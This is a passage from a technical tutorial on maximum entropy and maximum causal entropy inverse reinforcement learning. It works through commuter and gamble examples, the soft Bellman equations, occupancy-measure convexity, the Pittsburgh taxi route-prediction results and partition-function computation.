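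For any distribution that satisfies the constraints, the multiplier terms in L are zero and L equals the entropy. The expression above is the largest value of L over all distributions, so it is an upper bound on the entropy of every distribution that satisfies the constraints. Each θ gives one such bound, and the dual problem is to find the lowest. Because the original problem is convex, the lowest bound equals the maximum entropy.

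Reversing the sign turns this into a maximisation of the dual objective, θ·F(E) − log Z(θ), which is also the average log-likelihood of the recorded paths. Fitting a log-linear model by maximum likelihood therefore gives the same θ, and the same distribution, as starting from Jaynes's maximum entropy principle.

The duality also reduces the number of unknowns from one per path to one per feature, although Z(θ) still has a term for every path.

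### Gradient and curvature

Differentiating log Z(θ) with respect to one weight θₖ gives

∂ log Z/∂θₖ = Σᵢ fᵢₖ exp(θ·fᵢ)/Z(θ) = Fₖ(θ)

The gradient of the dual objective is therefore F(E) − F(θ), the observed feature expectation minus the model's. If drivers in the model pay more tolls than real drivers do, a gradient step lowers the weight on tolls. At the optimum the two expectations are equal, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies here too. The model also reproduces the expert's mistakes, so a navigation app that sampled routes from the fitted model would send one driver in ten down the back road.

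A second differentiation gives

∂² log Z/∂θⱼ∂θₖ = E[fⱼfₖ] − E[fⱼ]E[fₖ]

which is the covariance of features j and k under the model. The lecture notes *Variational Inference and Mean Field* state both results for log-linear models in general and conclude from them that log Z is convex. The reason is that the curvature of log Z in any direction u is the variance of u·f, and a variance is never negative. The fit is therefore a convex problem however many paths there are. The observed data do not appear in the second derivative at all. They tilt the objective but do not bend it.

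The curvature is zero only in a direction u for which u·f is the same on every path, as with the "number of trips" feature. Geyer (2009), in *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession*, calls this a direction of constancy and regards it as at worst a computational nuisance, since all the optimal weights give the same probabilities. That is reasonable when the goal is to predict the same choices again, but the choice among those weights could matter when the reward is carried over to a new city, where the feature might vary between routes.

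### Fitting the three routes

For the three routes, the equations have a solution in closed form. The ratio of two probabilities doesn't involve Z, so log(p₃/p₂) is the difference between the rewards of the back road and the main road. They differ by six minutes and no tolls:

6θ_min = log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609, so θ_min = −0.268

The toll road saves four minutes compared with the main road and adds one toll:

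−4θ_min + θ_toll = log(0.4/0.5) = −0.223, so θ_toll = −1.296

The ratio of the two weights implies that a toll is as bad as 4.8 minutes of travel. The average log-likelihood is −0.943, compared with −1.10 for zero weights and −1.32 for the invented weights (−1, −5). The invented weights have nearly the right ratio, with a toll as bad as five minutes of travel, but they fit badly because they are almost four times too large, which makes the predicted drivers far too consistent.

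A general solver would follow the gradient, starting from zero weights. At those weights, the model assigns each route a probability of one third, which gives averages of 14.67 minutes and 0.33 tolls. The gradient is (13 − 14.67, 0.4 − 0.33) = (−1.67, 0.07), so the first small step makes the weight on tolls slightly positive. As the weight on minutes falls, the model assigns too much probability to the toll road, and the weight on tolls turns negative. The solver can change direction like this without getting stuck at a lower local maximum, because the objective is concave.

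At the optimum, the model's variance is 9 for minutes and 0.24 for tolls, with a covariance of −1.2. The covariance matrix has a positive determinant, 0.72, so the objective curves in every direction and the optimum is unique. The inverse of this matrix also gives the usual approximate standard errors. If 100 drivers supplied the data and the model were correct, these would be about 0.06 for the weight on minutes and 0.35 for the weight on tolls.

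### When the weights run off to infinity

Now suppose every driver takes the toll road. The observed feature expectation is (10, 1), and the only distribution that matches it puts everyone on that route. A log-linear model can approach this distribution but can't reach it. The average log-likelihood is −0.018 with weights (−1, 0) and −0.0003 with weights (−2, 0), and it keeps rising towards zero as the first weight decreases further.

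Each route is a point on a graph, with minutes on one axis and tolls on the other. Mixtures of the routes can produce exactly the averages in the triangle between the three points. If the observed averages are strictly inside the triangle, finite weights reproduce them. If they are on an edge or at a corner, some route must have zero probability, so no finite weights maximize the dual objective. The maximum entropy distribution always exists, however, and Dudík and colleagues prove that the model converges to it if a sequence of weights brings the dual objective to its upper limit.

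Geyer calls a direction δ a direction of recession if the likelihood never falls as θ moves along it. Equivalently, no path has a higher value of δ·f than the observed average. When everyone takes the toll road, one such direction is (−1, 0), which describes drivers in a hurry, and another is (0, 1), which describes drivers who enjoy paying tolls. As θ moves along either direction, the predicted probability of taking the toll road approaches 1.

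Geyer points out that usually only part of the distribution degenerates. If 40% of drivers take the toll road, 60% the main road and nobody the back road, the averages (12.4, 0.4) are on an edge of the triangle. The direction of recession is (−1, −4). Moving the weights in this direction lowers the rewards of the toll road and the main road equally and that of the back road by more. The back road's probability therefore tends to zero while the 40/60 split stays the same, and the number of minutes a toll is worth tends to four. *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (2018) describes how to remove the outcomes that the limit rules out, here the back road, and fit the rest with standard software.

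An infinite weight is implausible, so Geyer replaces it with a one-sided confidence interval. The interval starts at the point along the direction of recession where the probability of seeing no one take the back road is 5%, and it extends from there to infinity. If the 40/60 split came from 100 drivers, the interval for the weight on minutes runs from −0.50 to minus infinity, and the back road's share is between zero and 3%.

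The problem is easy to miss. In Geyer's example with 128 categories and 64 parameters, sixteen categories had a fitted mean of zero, but the standard R function returned finite numbers without a warning. The same problem arises in route data when no recorded trip contains a particular feature. For example, if no driver in the record makes a hard left turn, and every destination is reachable without one, the likelihood rises as the weight on hard left turns falls without limit. Geyer detects such cases by solving a sequence of linear programmes, which takes little computation for a table of 128 categories but would need a different formulation for the paths through a city.

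### Tolerances and penalties

The averages in F(E) come from a sample, so there is little reason to match them exactly. Dudík and colleagues faced this problem when mapping where bird species live, often from a hundred sightings or fewer. With enough features, exact matching makes the estimated distribution zero at every value absent from the sightings. They therefore require only that the model's average for feature j be within βⱼ of the observed average.

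This relaxation has a simple dual. Suppose the entropy problem may aim at any target F(E) + u, as long as |uⱼ| ≤ βⱼ for each feature. For a given target, the dual is to minimise log Z(θ) − θ·(F(E) + u) over θ. The analyst picks the target that allows the most entropy, so u takes the sign opposite to θ in every component and contributes Σⱼ βⱼ|θⱼ|. Switching back to maximisation, the objective becomes

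θ·F(E) − log Z(θ) − Σⱼ βⱼ|θⱼ|

The last term is an L1 penalty like the one Ng and Russell placed on rewards, but here βⱼ is the error the analyst expects in the average of feature j. The weight on feature j is exactly zero unless the model would otherwise miss that average by more than βⱼ. If the analyst instead penalizes squared deviations from the observed averages, the dual gains a penalty on the squared length of θ. Both objectives are still concave, and both have a finite maximum when every feature is penalized.

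Dudík and Schapire (2006) had presented this theory a year earlier in *Maximum entropy distribution estimation with generalized regularization*, which Ziebart and colleagues cite. In a Bayesian reading, the L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior on the weights and the squared penalty to a Gaussian prior. In *Unifying Divergence Minimization and Statistical Inference Via Convex Duality*, Altun and Smola (2006) prove the related result that the dual of approximate maximum entropy estimation is maximum a posteriori estimation, which finds the most probable parameters given a prior and the data.

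Dudík and colleagues also show how large the tolerance should be. For n features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and m independent samples, they set

β = √(log(2n/δ)/(2m))

With probability at least 1 − δ, every observed average is then within β of its true value. The expected log-loss of the fitted model on new data exceeds that of any other weights θ* by at most 2β times the sum of the absolute values of θ*. β depends on the number of features only through its logarithm. With 1,850 samples and 95% confidence, going from 22 features to 2,200 raises β from 0.043 to 0.055. This guarantee about prediction holds even if the people in the data don't follow a log-linear model, but it doesn't bound the distance between the fitted weights and anyone's true reward.

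A penalty makes the weights finite when every commuter takes the toll road, but the weights then depend on the tolerances the analyst chooses. With a tolerance of 1 minute and 0.1 tolls, the optimum is 0 per minute and +2.89 per toll, which describes a driver who likes paying tolls and is indifferent to time. Tightening the tolerance on minutes to 0.1 gives −0.92 per minute and 0 per toll, which describes a driver in a hurry, though the recorded trips support both descriptions equally well.

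Penalties also change the fitted weights when a finite maximum already exists. For the original 40/50/10 split, tolerances of 0.2 minutes and 0.02 tolls shrink the weights on minutes and tolls to −0.18 and −0.75, so a toll is equivalent to 4.2 minutes instead of 4.8.

### Normalising action by action

A model can also assign probabilities to single actions. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), assume that the expert in state s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(αQ*(s,a)). Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking a once and acting optimally afterward, and α represents confidence in the expert's ability to pick good actions. This is the same as the log-linear model when there is only one decision, as in the commuter example, but not when there are two or more in a row.

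Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths from A to B. At the first junction, the driver chooses between path 3 and a road that later splits into paths 1 and 2. Both first actions lead to the same return, so the action model gives each 50%, and the later split leaves paths 1 and 2 with 25% each. The trajectory model gives each path a third. The action model divides probability among the alternatives at each junction, so a path with few branches along it gets extra probability. Researchers who work on labelling sequences of text call this label bias. This bias also makes the predicted probabilities depend on the direction of travel, since a driver going from B to A meets the junctions in a different order.

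Label bias can reverse the ranking of paths. Suppose path 3 is worse than the other two by 0.3 and α is 1. The action model still makes path 3 the most likely, at 43% against 29% for each of the others, whereas the trajectory model gives it 27% and the others 36% each. When the paths are equally good, equal thirds is not always the better prediction. If paths 1 and 2 share nearly their whole length, most people would think of them as one route, and a 50% probability for path 3 and 25% for each of the others looks more sensible.

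The action model's log-likelihood also need not be concave. Q* is the best return over all policies, and each policy's return is linear in θ, so Q* is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. Q* replaces the linear term θ·F(E) in the log-likelihood, which leaves one convex term minus another, and such a difference need not be concave.

The likelihood has two separate peaks in the following small example. From A, a driver can take a direct road with reward 0, or drive to a junction and choose between a northern road with reward θ and a southern one with reward −θ. Ten per cent of drivers take the direct road, 45% go north and 45% go south. The value of reaching the junction is |θ|, so either a positive or a negative θ helps to explain why 90% of drivers go there. With α = 1, the peaks are at θ = 0.36 and θ = −0.36, with a local minimum at zero. The trajectory model has a single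 peak at θ = 0. It fits the data better here, with an average log-likelihood of −1.10 against −1.25, although neither model can reproduce the 10/45/45 split.

Ramachandran and Amir combine the likelihood with a prior over rewards and draw samples from the posterior, the distribution over rewards given the data, instead of searching for the best peak. They consider the posterior's mean more representative than its highest point because the posterior typically has several peaks. To act well, the learner needs only the mean reward. A fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. The optimal policy for the mean reward therefore has the smallest expected loss.

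Their sampler, PolicyWalk, takes random steps on a grid of reward vectors. Evaluating the posterior at a new point requires Q*, which normally means solving the MDP from scratch. PolicyWalk instead keeps the optimal policy for its current reward and checks whether that policy is still optimal at the next point. It often is, and when it isn't, a few rounds of updates are usually enough to make it optimal again. On random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect simulated experts, the posterior mean was closer to the true reward than the estimate from Ng and Russell's method, and it led to better policies.

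Ramachandran and Amir prove that the sampler converges in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps for N states if the prior is uniform and the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They call this condition harmless because rescaling a reward doesn't change the optimal policy. But rescaling changes the likelihood unless α grows to compensate. Under their condition, the log-likelihood varies by at most a fixed amount across the allowed rewards, however large the MDP, so the expert's actions can move the posterior only a limited distance from the prior. If α grows in proportion to N, the bound in the proof becomes exponential in N.

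Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use gradient ascent to increase the action model's likelihood. Q* is not differentiable where the optimal policy changes, so they approximate its derivative by holding the policy fixed. On a grid world and a sailing simulator, this method did better than two others, including Syed and Schapire's iterative algorithm. A method can therefore work well in practice even if its likelihood has several peaks, but nothing guarantees that the peak it finds is the highest.

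### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the trajectory model in 2008 on what they believed was the largest data set in IRL at the time. They recorded GPS positions from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. After matching the positions to roads, they split the record into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They trained on 20% of the remaining trips and tested on the other 80% (7,403 trips).

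Each road segment was a state, and the destination was an absorbing state where reward stops accumulating. The 22 features were the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed level and on each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind, from straight on to hard left. All trips shared one set of weights, whatever their destination. To save time, the researchers maximised the probability of each recorded path within a fixed class of reasonably good paths.

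They compared five ways of predicting a route from its start and destination. The simplest picks the fastest route, given assumed speeds for each road. The second is maximum margin planning. Two others use the action model: one predicts its most likely path, and the other predicts the lowest-cost path under its learned weights. The first results column gives the average share of a trip's distance that the prediction got right, and the second gives the percentage of trips where it got at least 90% of the distance right.

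| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action model, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model, lowest cost | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Trajectory model | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The trajectory model performed best on every measure. Ziebart and colleagues report that the improvements are significant at the 1% level, but they are modest. The model matched one percentage point more of the distance than the better version of the action model, and about six points more than the fastest route, which requires no learning.

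The gap in log-probability looks more impressive, since a difference of 1.06 makes a typical path almost three times as probable, but it is harder to interpret. Ziebart and colleagues describe these numbers as results for training paths in one place and for withheld paths in another. If they also normalised the trajectory model over the restricted class of good paths, some of its advantage would come from dividing the probability among fewer paths.

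Because the model assigns a probability to every path, it can also guess where a driver is going. Suppose a taxi has driven from A to B. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of each destination is proportional to its prior probability times

(sum of exp(reward) over all paths from B to the destination) / (sum of exp(reward) over all paths from A to the destination)

The ratio is small for a destination that the driver has been moving away from. Ziebart and colleagues tried this with five destinations around the city. In one example, a westward start made the three eastern destinations very improbable, while the choice between the two western ones depended mainly on the prior. This calculation isn't possible with maximum margin planning because it assigns no probabilities.

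## Random environments and causal entropy

The trajectory model assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, which is roughly true for routes on a road map. A gambler or a robot on a slippery floor chooses only the actions, and chance helps determine what happens next. Ziebart and colleagues proposed an approximation for such cases in 2008. It keeps the fitting problem convex, but it predicts badly because it treats chance outcomes as if people chose them.

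### Luck treated as choice

Suppose a person can take a safe action that pays 1, or a gamble that pays 3 or −3 with equal probability. Her reward is the payment, so the gamble is worth 0 on average. The approximation multiplies the exponentiated reward of each path by the probabilities of the chance events along it:

P(path) ∝ exp(θ·f_path) × Π P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

The safe path gets a weight of e¹ = 2.72, the winning gamble ½e³ = 10.04 and the losing gamble ½e⁻³ = 0.02. The predicted probability of gambling is therefore 10.07/12.79 = 0.79.

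A policy that gambles that often earns 0.21 on average. The paths in the model average 2.56 because 99.8% of their gambles are wins, and no policy can produce this distribution with a fair coin. Matching the distribution's feature expectation to the expert's therefore no longer guarantees that the learned policy does as well as the expert.

The approximation replaces a formula that Ziebart and colleagues considered generally intractable. That formula lists every way the chance events could turn out, applies the deterministic model to each, and averages the results. In the example, it gives an 88% probability of gambling if the coin will win and 2% if it will lose, for an average of 45%. These probabilities describe someone who sees how the coin lands before she bets. Ziebart and colleagues derived the approximation by assuming that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that the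 partition function is the same for every outcome. The example violates the second assumption, since the partition function is 22.8 for a winning coin and 2.8 for a losing one.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a more extreme example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe path of two moves, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal in one move half the time and otherwise gives a reward of −100. The trajectory model subtracts only log 2, about 0.69, from the successful shortcut's reward to account for its 50% chance. If the reward on the second move is discounted by γ, the model gives the shortcut a higher probability than the safe path whenever γ is below about 0.31. Raising the loss from 100 to a million would make practically no difference, since exp(−100) is already close to zero.

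The bias also distorts fitted weights. Suppose a person's true weight on payments is 1 and she gambles 27% of the time, as the causal model described below predicts. She earns 0.73 on average. Maximum likelihood under the approximation gives a weight of 0.05, because any larger weight would make gamblers in the model win too often. The fitted weight wrongly suggests that money hardly matters to her.

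Ziebart and colleagues' own algorithm instead computes the model's averages by deriving action probabilities from the approximation and combining them with the real transition probabilities. A match found this way restores the performance guarantee, but no weight produces one in this example. The approximation gives gambling a probability of at least 48.6% at every weight, so the average payment can't exceed 0.51.

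The likelihood under the approximation is still concave, so checking convexity would not reveal any of this. It is θ·F(E) minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials with fixed positive coefficients, plus a constant, which is the same form as Dudík and colleagues' model with a default distribution. A solver will find the weight of 0.05 without difficulty. The Pittsburgh results are unaffected, because Ziebart and colleagues modelled the road network as a deterministic MDP.

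### Entropy of the actions alone

*Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to random transitions. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) changed the quantity that the analyst maximises to causal entropy. Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), applied the idea to control, decision theory and games. Causal entropy was designed for settings where information arrives gradually, so each choice can depend only on what has already happened.

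The causal entropy of a policy is the expected randomness of its actions, each conditioned on the past and the present state only. With a discount factor, and for a policy that looks only at the current state, it is

H(π) = E[−Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

Ordinary entropy measures the randomness of the whole trajectory. Without discounting, Gleave and Toyer split it into two parts:

entropy of the trajectory = Σ H(sₜ|sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁) + Σ H(aₜ|sₜ)

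The second sum is the causal entropy. The first comes from the randomness of the environment, and a policy can increase it by choosing actions with uncertain results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a 2018 survey, calls the first sum "bonus entropy".

The gamble shows how large the bonus can be. Suppose the analyst knows nothing about the person's earnings and chooses the policy for the person that maximises the entropy of the trajectory. If the person gambles with probability p, the choice contributes −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) to the entropy and the coin contributes p log 2. The total is largest at p = 2/3. Causal entropy leaves out the coin's contribution, so it is largest at p = 1/2.

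Another candidate, the entropy of the actions given the whole sequence of states, is zero here for every policy, because the payments 1, 3 and −3 reveal which action the person took. Maximizing it therefore can't help choose between policies. Causal entropy avoids this problem by conditioning each action only on earlier actions and the states observed so far.

Gleave and Toyer also mention a justification for maximum entropy that doesn't depend on Jaynes's argument about ignorance. Suppose an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those that fit the data, and a forecaster's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave the outcome. Forecasting with the maximum entropy distribution minimises her worst-case expected loss.

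### The soft Bellman equations

The new problem is to maximise H(π) over policies, subject to F(π) = F(E). Give the feature constraints a vector of multipliers θ, as before. The Lagrangian is

H(π) + θ·(F(π) − F(E)) = E[Σ γᵗ (θ·f(sₜ,aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ))] − θ·F(E)

The last term doesn't depend on the policy. Maximising the rest is like solving an ordinary MDP with reward θ·f, except that the reward for each action also includes a bonus of −log π(a|s), which is larger for less probable actions.

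Work backwards from the last step. In state s, with one action left, the best probabilities p(a) maximise Σ p(a)(θ·f(s,a) − log p(a)) and must add to one. The calculation that gave the log-linear model for paths applies again, now to a single choice. The solution is p(a) ∝ exp(θ·f(s,a)), and the maximum itself is log Σₐ exp(θ·f(s,a)). Call this maximum V(s). One step earlier, an action is worth its reward plus the discounted expected V of the next state, and the same calculation gives the probabilities there. Repeating it back to the start gives the soft Bellman equations:

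Q(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + γE[V(s′)|s,a]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

When the number of steps is fixed, all three functions also depend on the time. Their equations differ from the ordinary Bellman equations only by replacing the maximum over actions with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The resulting policy is a softmax, so each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value. Rawat and Rust show that economists reached the same equations from a different assumption.

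The person facing the gamble has Q = 1 for the safe action and Q = 0 for the gamble, so she gambles with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. The 2008 recursion, written in the same notation, has

Q(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + log E[exp V(s′)|s,a]

The two recursions disagree only because they take the logarithm at different points. The logarithm of an average exponential is never below the average of the exponents, and it depends mostly on the best outcomes. The gamble's value is therefore log(½e³ + ½e⁻³) = 2.31, well above the safe payment of 1. When each action has only one possible next state, the logarithm and the exponential cancel and the two recursions agree.

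On deterministic maps, the causal model therefore avoids label bias, as the trajectory model does, even though it assigns probabilities action by action. In the example with three equally good paths, the road that later splits has a soft value of log 2, and path 3 has a soft value of 0, so the driver takes that road two thirds of the time and each path has probability one third. Ramachandran and Amir's model also works action by action, but it has label bias because its Q* depends only on the value of the best continuation, not on how many continuations there are.

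The causal model also assumes that people are risk-neutral, because it compares actions by expected value. An analyst who thinks people enjoy or fear gambling has to add a feature to represent that preference.

### A convex programme over occupancy measures

Gleave and Toyer point out that maximising causal entropy over policies is not a convex problem in general, because the probability of reaching a state depends on the product of the probabilities of earlier choices. Suppose a driver continues past one junction with probability p and past the next with probability q, and a quarter of recorded drivers get past both. The feature constraint is then pq = 1/4. The policies (1/4, 1) and (1, 1/4) both satisfy it, but their midpoint, (5/8, 5/8), sends 39% of drivers past both junctions, so the set of admissible policies is not convex.

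Occupancy measures remove the products. The unknowns become the frequency of continuing at the first junction and the frequency of continuing at the second, and the constraint simply sets the second frequency to 1/4. In general, the problem is:

maximise −Σ μ(s,a) log(μ(s,a)/μ(s)), where μ(s) = Σₐ μ(s,a)

subject to

- Σ μ(s,a) f(s,a) = F(E)
- the Bellman flow constraints, with μ(s,a) ≥ 0

The constraints are linear, and the flow constraints are the same as in Syed, Bowling and Schapire's linear programme, which had a different objective. The ratio μ(s,a)/μ(s) is the policy, so the objective here is the causal entropy. It is concave because −x log(x/y) is jointly concave in x and y. The problem is therefore a convex programme, however random the transitions are.

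The optimal policy is also unique, apart from states it never visits. If two policies differ in a state that both visit, averaging their occupancy measures gives a policy with strictly more causal entropy than the average of their causal entropies, so they can't both be optimal. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) uses the same translation between policies and occupancy measures outside IRL, and notes that it is one-to-one for policies that give every action a positive probability.

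*Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) reports that maximising ordinary entropy is non-convex even in an MDP, whereas maximising causal entropy is convex. For the joint entropy of states and actions, this contrast depends on which variables are optimised. Both problems are convex over occupancy measures μ. The joint entropy adds to the causal entropy only the sum of μ(s,a) times the entropy of the transition from (s,a), which is linear in μ, so the objective stays concave. In a fully observed MDP, the reason to prefer causal entropy is therefore ordinary entropy's bias towards risk.

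The dual objective follows from the Lagrangian. For a given θ, the largest value of H(π) + θ·F(π) over all policies is the soft value of the start state, V(s₀). The dual problem is therefore to maximise

θ·F(E) − V(s₀)

For each policy π, the function H(π) + θ·F(π) is linear in θ. V(s₀) is the maximum of these functions over all policies, so it is convex in θ, and the dual objective is concave. This holds for any transition probabilities. The gradient of the dual objective is F(E) − F(π), the observed feature expectation minus that of the softmax policy under the real transitions. When the gradient is zero, that policy matches the expert's feature expectations, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies again.

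On a deterministic map, V(s₀) equals log Z(θ), and the dual objective is the same as in the trajectory model. The weights can still grow without bound, for the same reason as before, if the observed averages lie on the boundary of the set that policies can achieve.

### No final step, and many people at once

Many problems have no natural last step. With γ below 1, the analyst can drop the time index from the soft Bellman equations, and exactly one pair of functions Q and V satisfies them. This is because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials never changes by more than the largest change in its arguments, so each round of the recursion multiplies the distance between any two candidate value functions by at most γ. Recorded trajectories are finite, but Gleave and Toyer suggest treating each as infinite, staying in an absorbing state after the task is complete.

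Zhou, Bloem and Bambos worked out the infinite-horizon case in *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning* (2018). According to *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024), Zhou et al. state the problem in terms of policies that stay the same over time, find that the feature constraint makes it non-convex, and recover a convex problem by switching to occupancy measures. The entropy has to be discounted along with the reward, because otherwise a policy that keeps randomising for ever would have infinite entropy.

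The 2024 work extends the method to mean-field games, which model populations so large that each member responds to the overall distribution of the others rather than to individuals. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) allows a richer class of rewards in the same discounted setting. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, replace the discounted reward with the long-run average reward per step.

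Without a discount factor, the usual argument for a unique solution to the soft Bellman equations fails, and the value function is determined only up to an added constant. Long-run averages may not exist. Alkır and colleagues therefore assume that under each policy, the state distribution converges to a single long-run distribution from any starting point. They also assume that the analyst knows the expert population's distribution over states, μ_E, and its average features exactly.

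For linear rewards, these assumptions make the problem very simple. Any admissible policy must leave the population's distribution at μ_E, so the occupancy measure is μ_E(s)π(a|s). How often people visit a state no longer depends on the policy, and the products that made the earlier problem non-convex disappear. The dual is the logarithm of a sum over the |S||A| state-action pairs, minus linear terms, and the sum requires no recursion over time. However, the dual has two extra multipliers for each state, one to keep the distribution at μ_E and one to make the flows balance.

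Alkır and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a constant step size suits this dual, since its curvature is bounded above everywhere. The curvature is also bounded below by a positive number on bounded sets of multipliers, provided that features, transitions and states vary independently enough across state-action pairs. Counting dimensions shows that, with k features, this condition requires k ≤ |S|(|A|−2) + 1, so if there are only two actions, it can hold for at most one feature. The condition also excludes any feature that depends only on the state. Such a feature has the same average under every admissible policy, so the data can't determine its weight.

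### When the log-likelihood is concave

In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) prove that for linear rewards the maximum likelihood problem is the dual of the maximum causal entropy problem, and conclude that the likelihood problem is concave. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) claimed convexity only for deterministic MDPs, and said in a footnote that the log-likelihood is non-convex for MDPs with random transitions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also found that the likelihood of the expert's actions is non-convex in general.

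Both positions are correct, because they concern different likelihoods. Zeng and colleagues average the log-likelihood over all the trajectories that the expert's policy could produce under the true transition probabilities. Gleave and Toyer note that the step from likelihood to dual fails for a finite sample of recorded trajectories, which is what an analyst has. They drop the term that causes the failure, and treat the result as a reasonable approximation when there are many demonstrations.

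Take one recorded trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, …, s_T that ends in a terminal state with value 0. Following Gleave and Toyer, weight the log-probability of each action by γᵗ. The weights make the result match the discounted dual, though for γ below 1 it is no longer the logarithm of a true probability. The soft Bellman equations give

Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = Σ γᵗ [θ·f(sₜ,aₜ) + γE[V(s′)|sₜ,aₜ] − V(sₜ)]

If the realised value V(sₜ₊₁) stood where the expected value stands, successive terms would cancel and leave only −V(s₀). Adding and subtracting it gives

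log-likelihood = θ·Σ γᵗ f(sₜ,aₜ) − V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ⁺¹ {E[V(s′)|sₜ,aₜ] − V(sₜ₊₁)}

The first two terms are the dual objective for this trajectory. The extra term sums the expected next value minus the realised one over the steps, so it measures how unlucky the person was. It is zero when transitions are deterministic. Its average is zero when the data follow the true transition probabilities exactly, which is why Zeng and colleagues' theorem holds. In any other sample, it is a difference between convex functions of θ, which need not be convex or concave.

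An invented example with γ = 1 shows that the extra term can destroy concavity. Action a leads with equal probability to state X or terminal state Y. In X, the person can choose between rewards of θ and −θ, while Y gives a reward of 0. Action b ends the process with reward 0. In the only recorded trajectory, the person chose a and landed in Y.

The soft value of X is log(e^θ + e^−θ), so Q(a) is half of that and Q(b) is 0. The realised value is 0, since Y is terminal.

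| θ | Dual objective | Expected minus realised next value | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.320 | 1.009 | −0.311 |
| 0 | −0.881 | 0.347 | −0.535 |
| 2 | −1.320 | 1.009 | −0.311 |

The log-likelihood here isn't concave, because it is lower at θ = 0 than at both θ = −2 and θ = 2. It has its minimum at θ = 0 and keeps rising towards a value of 0 as θ moves away in either direction, so it has no maximum. The dual objective has a single peak at θ = 0.

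Someone who picks a presumably hopes to reach X, which is worth more if one of its two options is very good. Her choice is therefore evidence that θ is far from zero, but not evidence about its sign. The likelihood reflects this evidence, but the dual objective uses only the observed reward features, which are zero because she never reached X.

In this example, the problem quickly becomes rare with more data. Suppose n out of N people choose a, and x of those n reach X. The log-likelihood is concave exactly when n/2 − x is at most 0.293N. If the true θ is zero, 29% of samples with one person break this condition, but only about 1% of samples with ten people do. The problem may persist longer in a large MDP, because even a long record can contain only one or two visits to most states.

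Trajectories that break off early can make the log-likelihood non-concave even on a deterministic map, because the cancellation then leaves γᵀV(s_T) at the end, with a plus sign. In the earlier example, a driver can take a direct road with reward 0 or go to a junction with a northern road worth θ and a southern one worth −θ. If her GPS signal fails at the junction, the log-likelihood of her recorded trip is −0.41 at θ = 0 and −0.12 at both θ = 2 and θ = −2. Discounting makes the leftover term small for long records.

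An analyst who wants a convex problem can always maximise the dual objective with sample averages in place of F(E). The algorithm of Zeng and colleagues in effect does this, since each step compares the features of sampled expert trajectories with those of trajectories from the current policy. But sample averages also reflect the luck of the people sampled. Suppose 100 people face the safe action and the gamble, and 27 of them gamble. If 16 win and 11 lose, the average payment is 0.88. To match it, the causal model has to choose the safe action 88% of the time, which takes a weight of 1.99. Maximising the likelihood of the actions, which depends only on the 73/27 split, gives a weight of 0.99. With 18 wins, the average payment is 1, the highest expected payment any policy can achieve. No finite weight matches that average, so the fitted weight grows without limit.

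In a footnote to the 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues address this loss of information. They observe that an analyst can make better use of finite data by removing the variance that chance adds to the feature averages, but that this makes the likelihood non-convex. They sketch a compromise that alternates between fitting the model to the current feature averages and improving those averages by running the fitted policy in the MDP. For one-step gambles, a simpler remedy is to replace each gambler's payment with its expected value of zero. The likelihood stays concave because the values of winning and losing are linear in θ. When people make further choices after the chance event, those values are nonlinear in θ, and the analyst has to choose between a concave objective and one that corrects for chance.

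## Computing the partition function

The log-likelihood θ·F(E) − log Z(θ) is concave whether there are three routes or a whole city of them, but a solver has to evaluate it at every step. Each evaluation requires summing over all paths to compute Z(θ), and each gradient requires averaging over the same paths to compute the model's feature expectation.

### Sums that factorise

Suppose a driver passes two junctions. The two ways onward have rewards a and b at the first, and c and d at the second. The partition function has four terms, but they factorise:

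e^(a+c) + e^(a+d) + e^(b+c) + e^(b+d) = (e^a + e^b)(e^c + e^d)

Each additional junction doubles the number of terms on the left and adds one factor on the right, so 50 junctions give 2⁵⁰ terms on the left and 50 factors on the right. The sum factors this way because a path's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards, so the exponential of the path's reward is a product.

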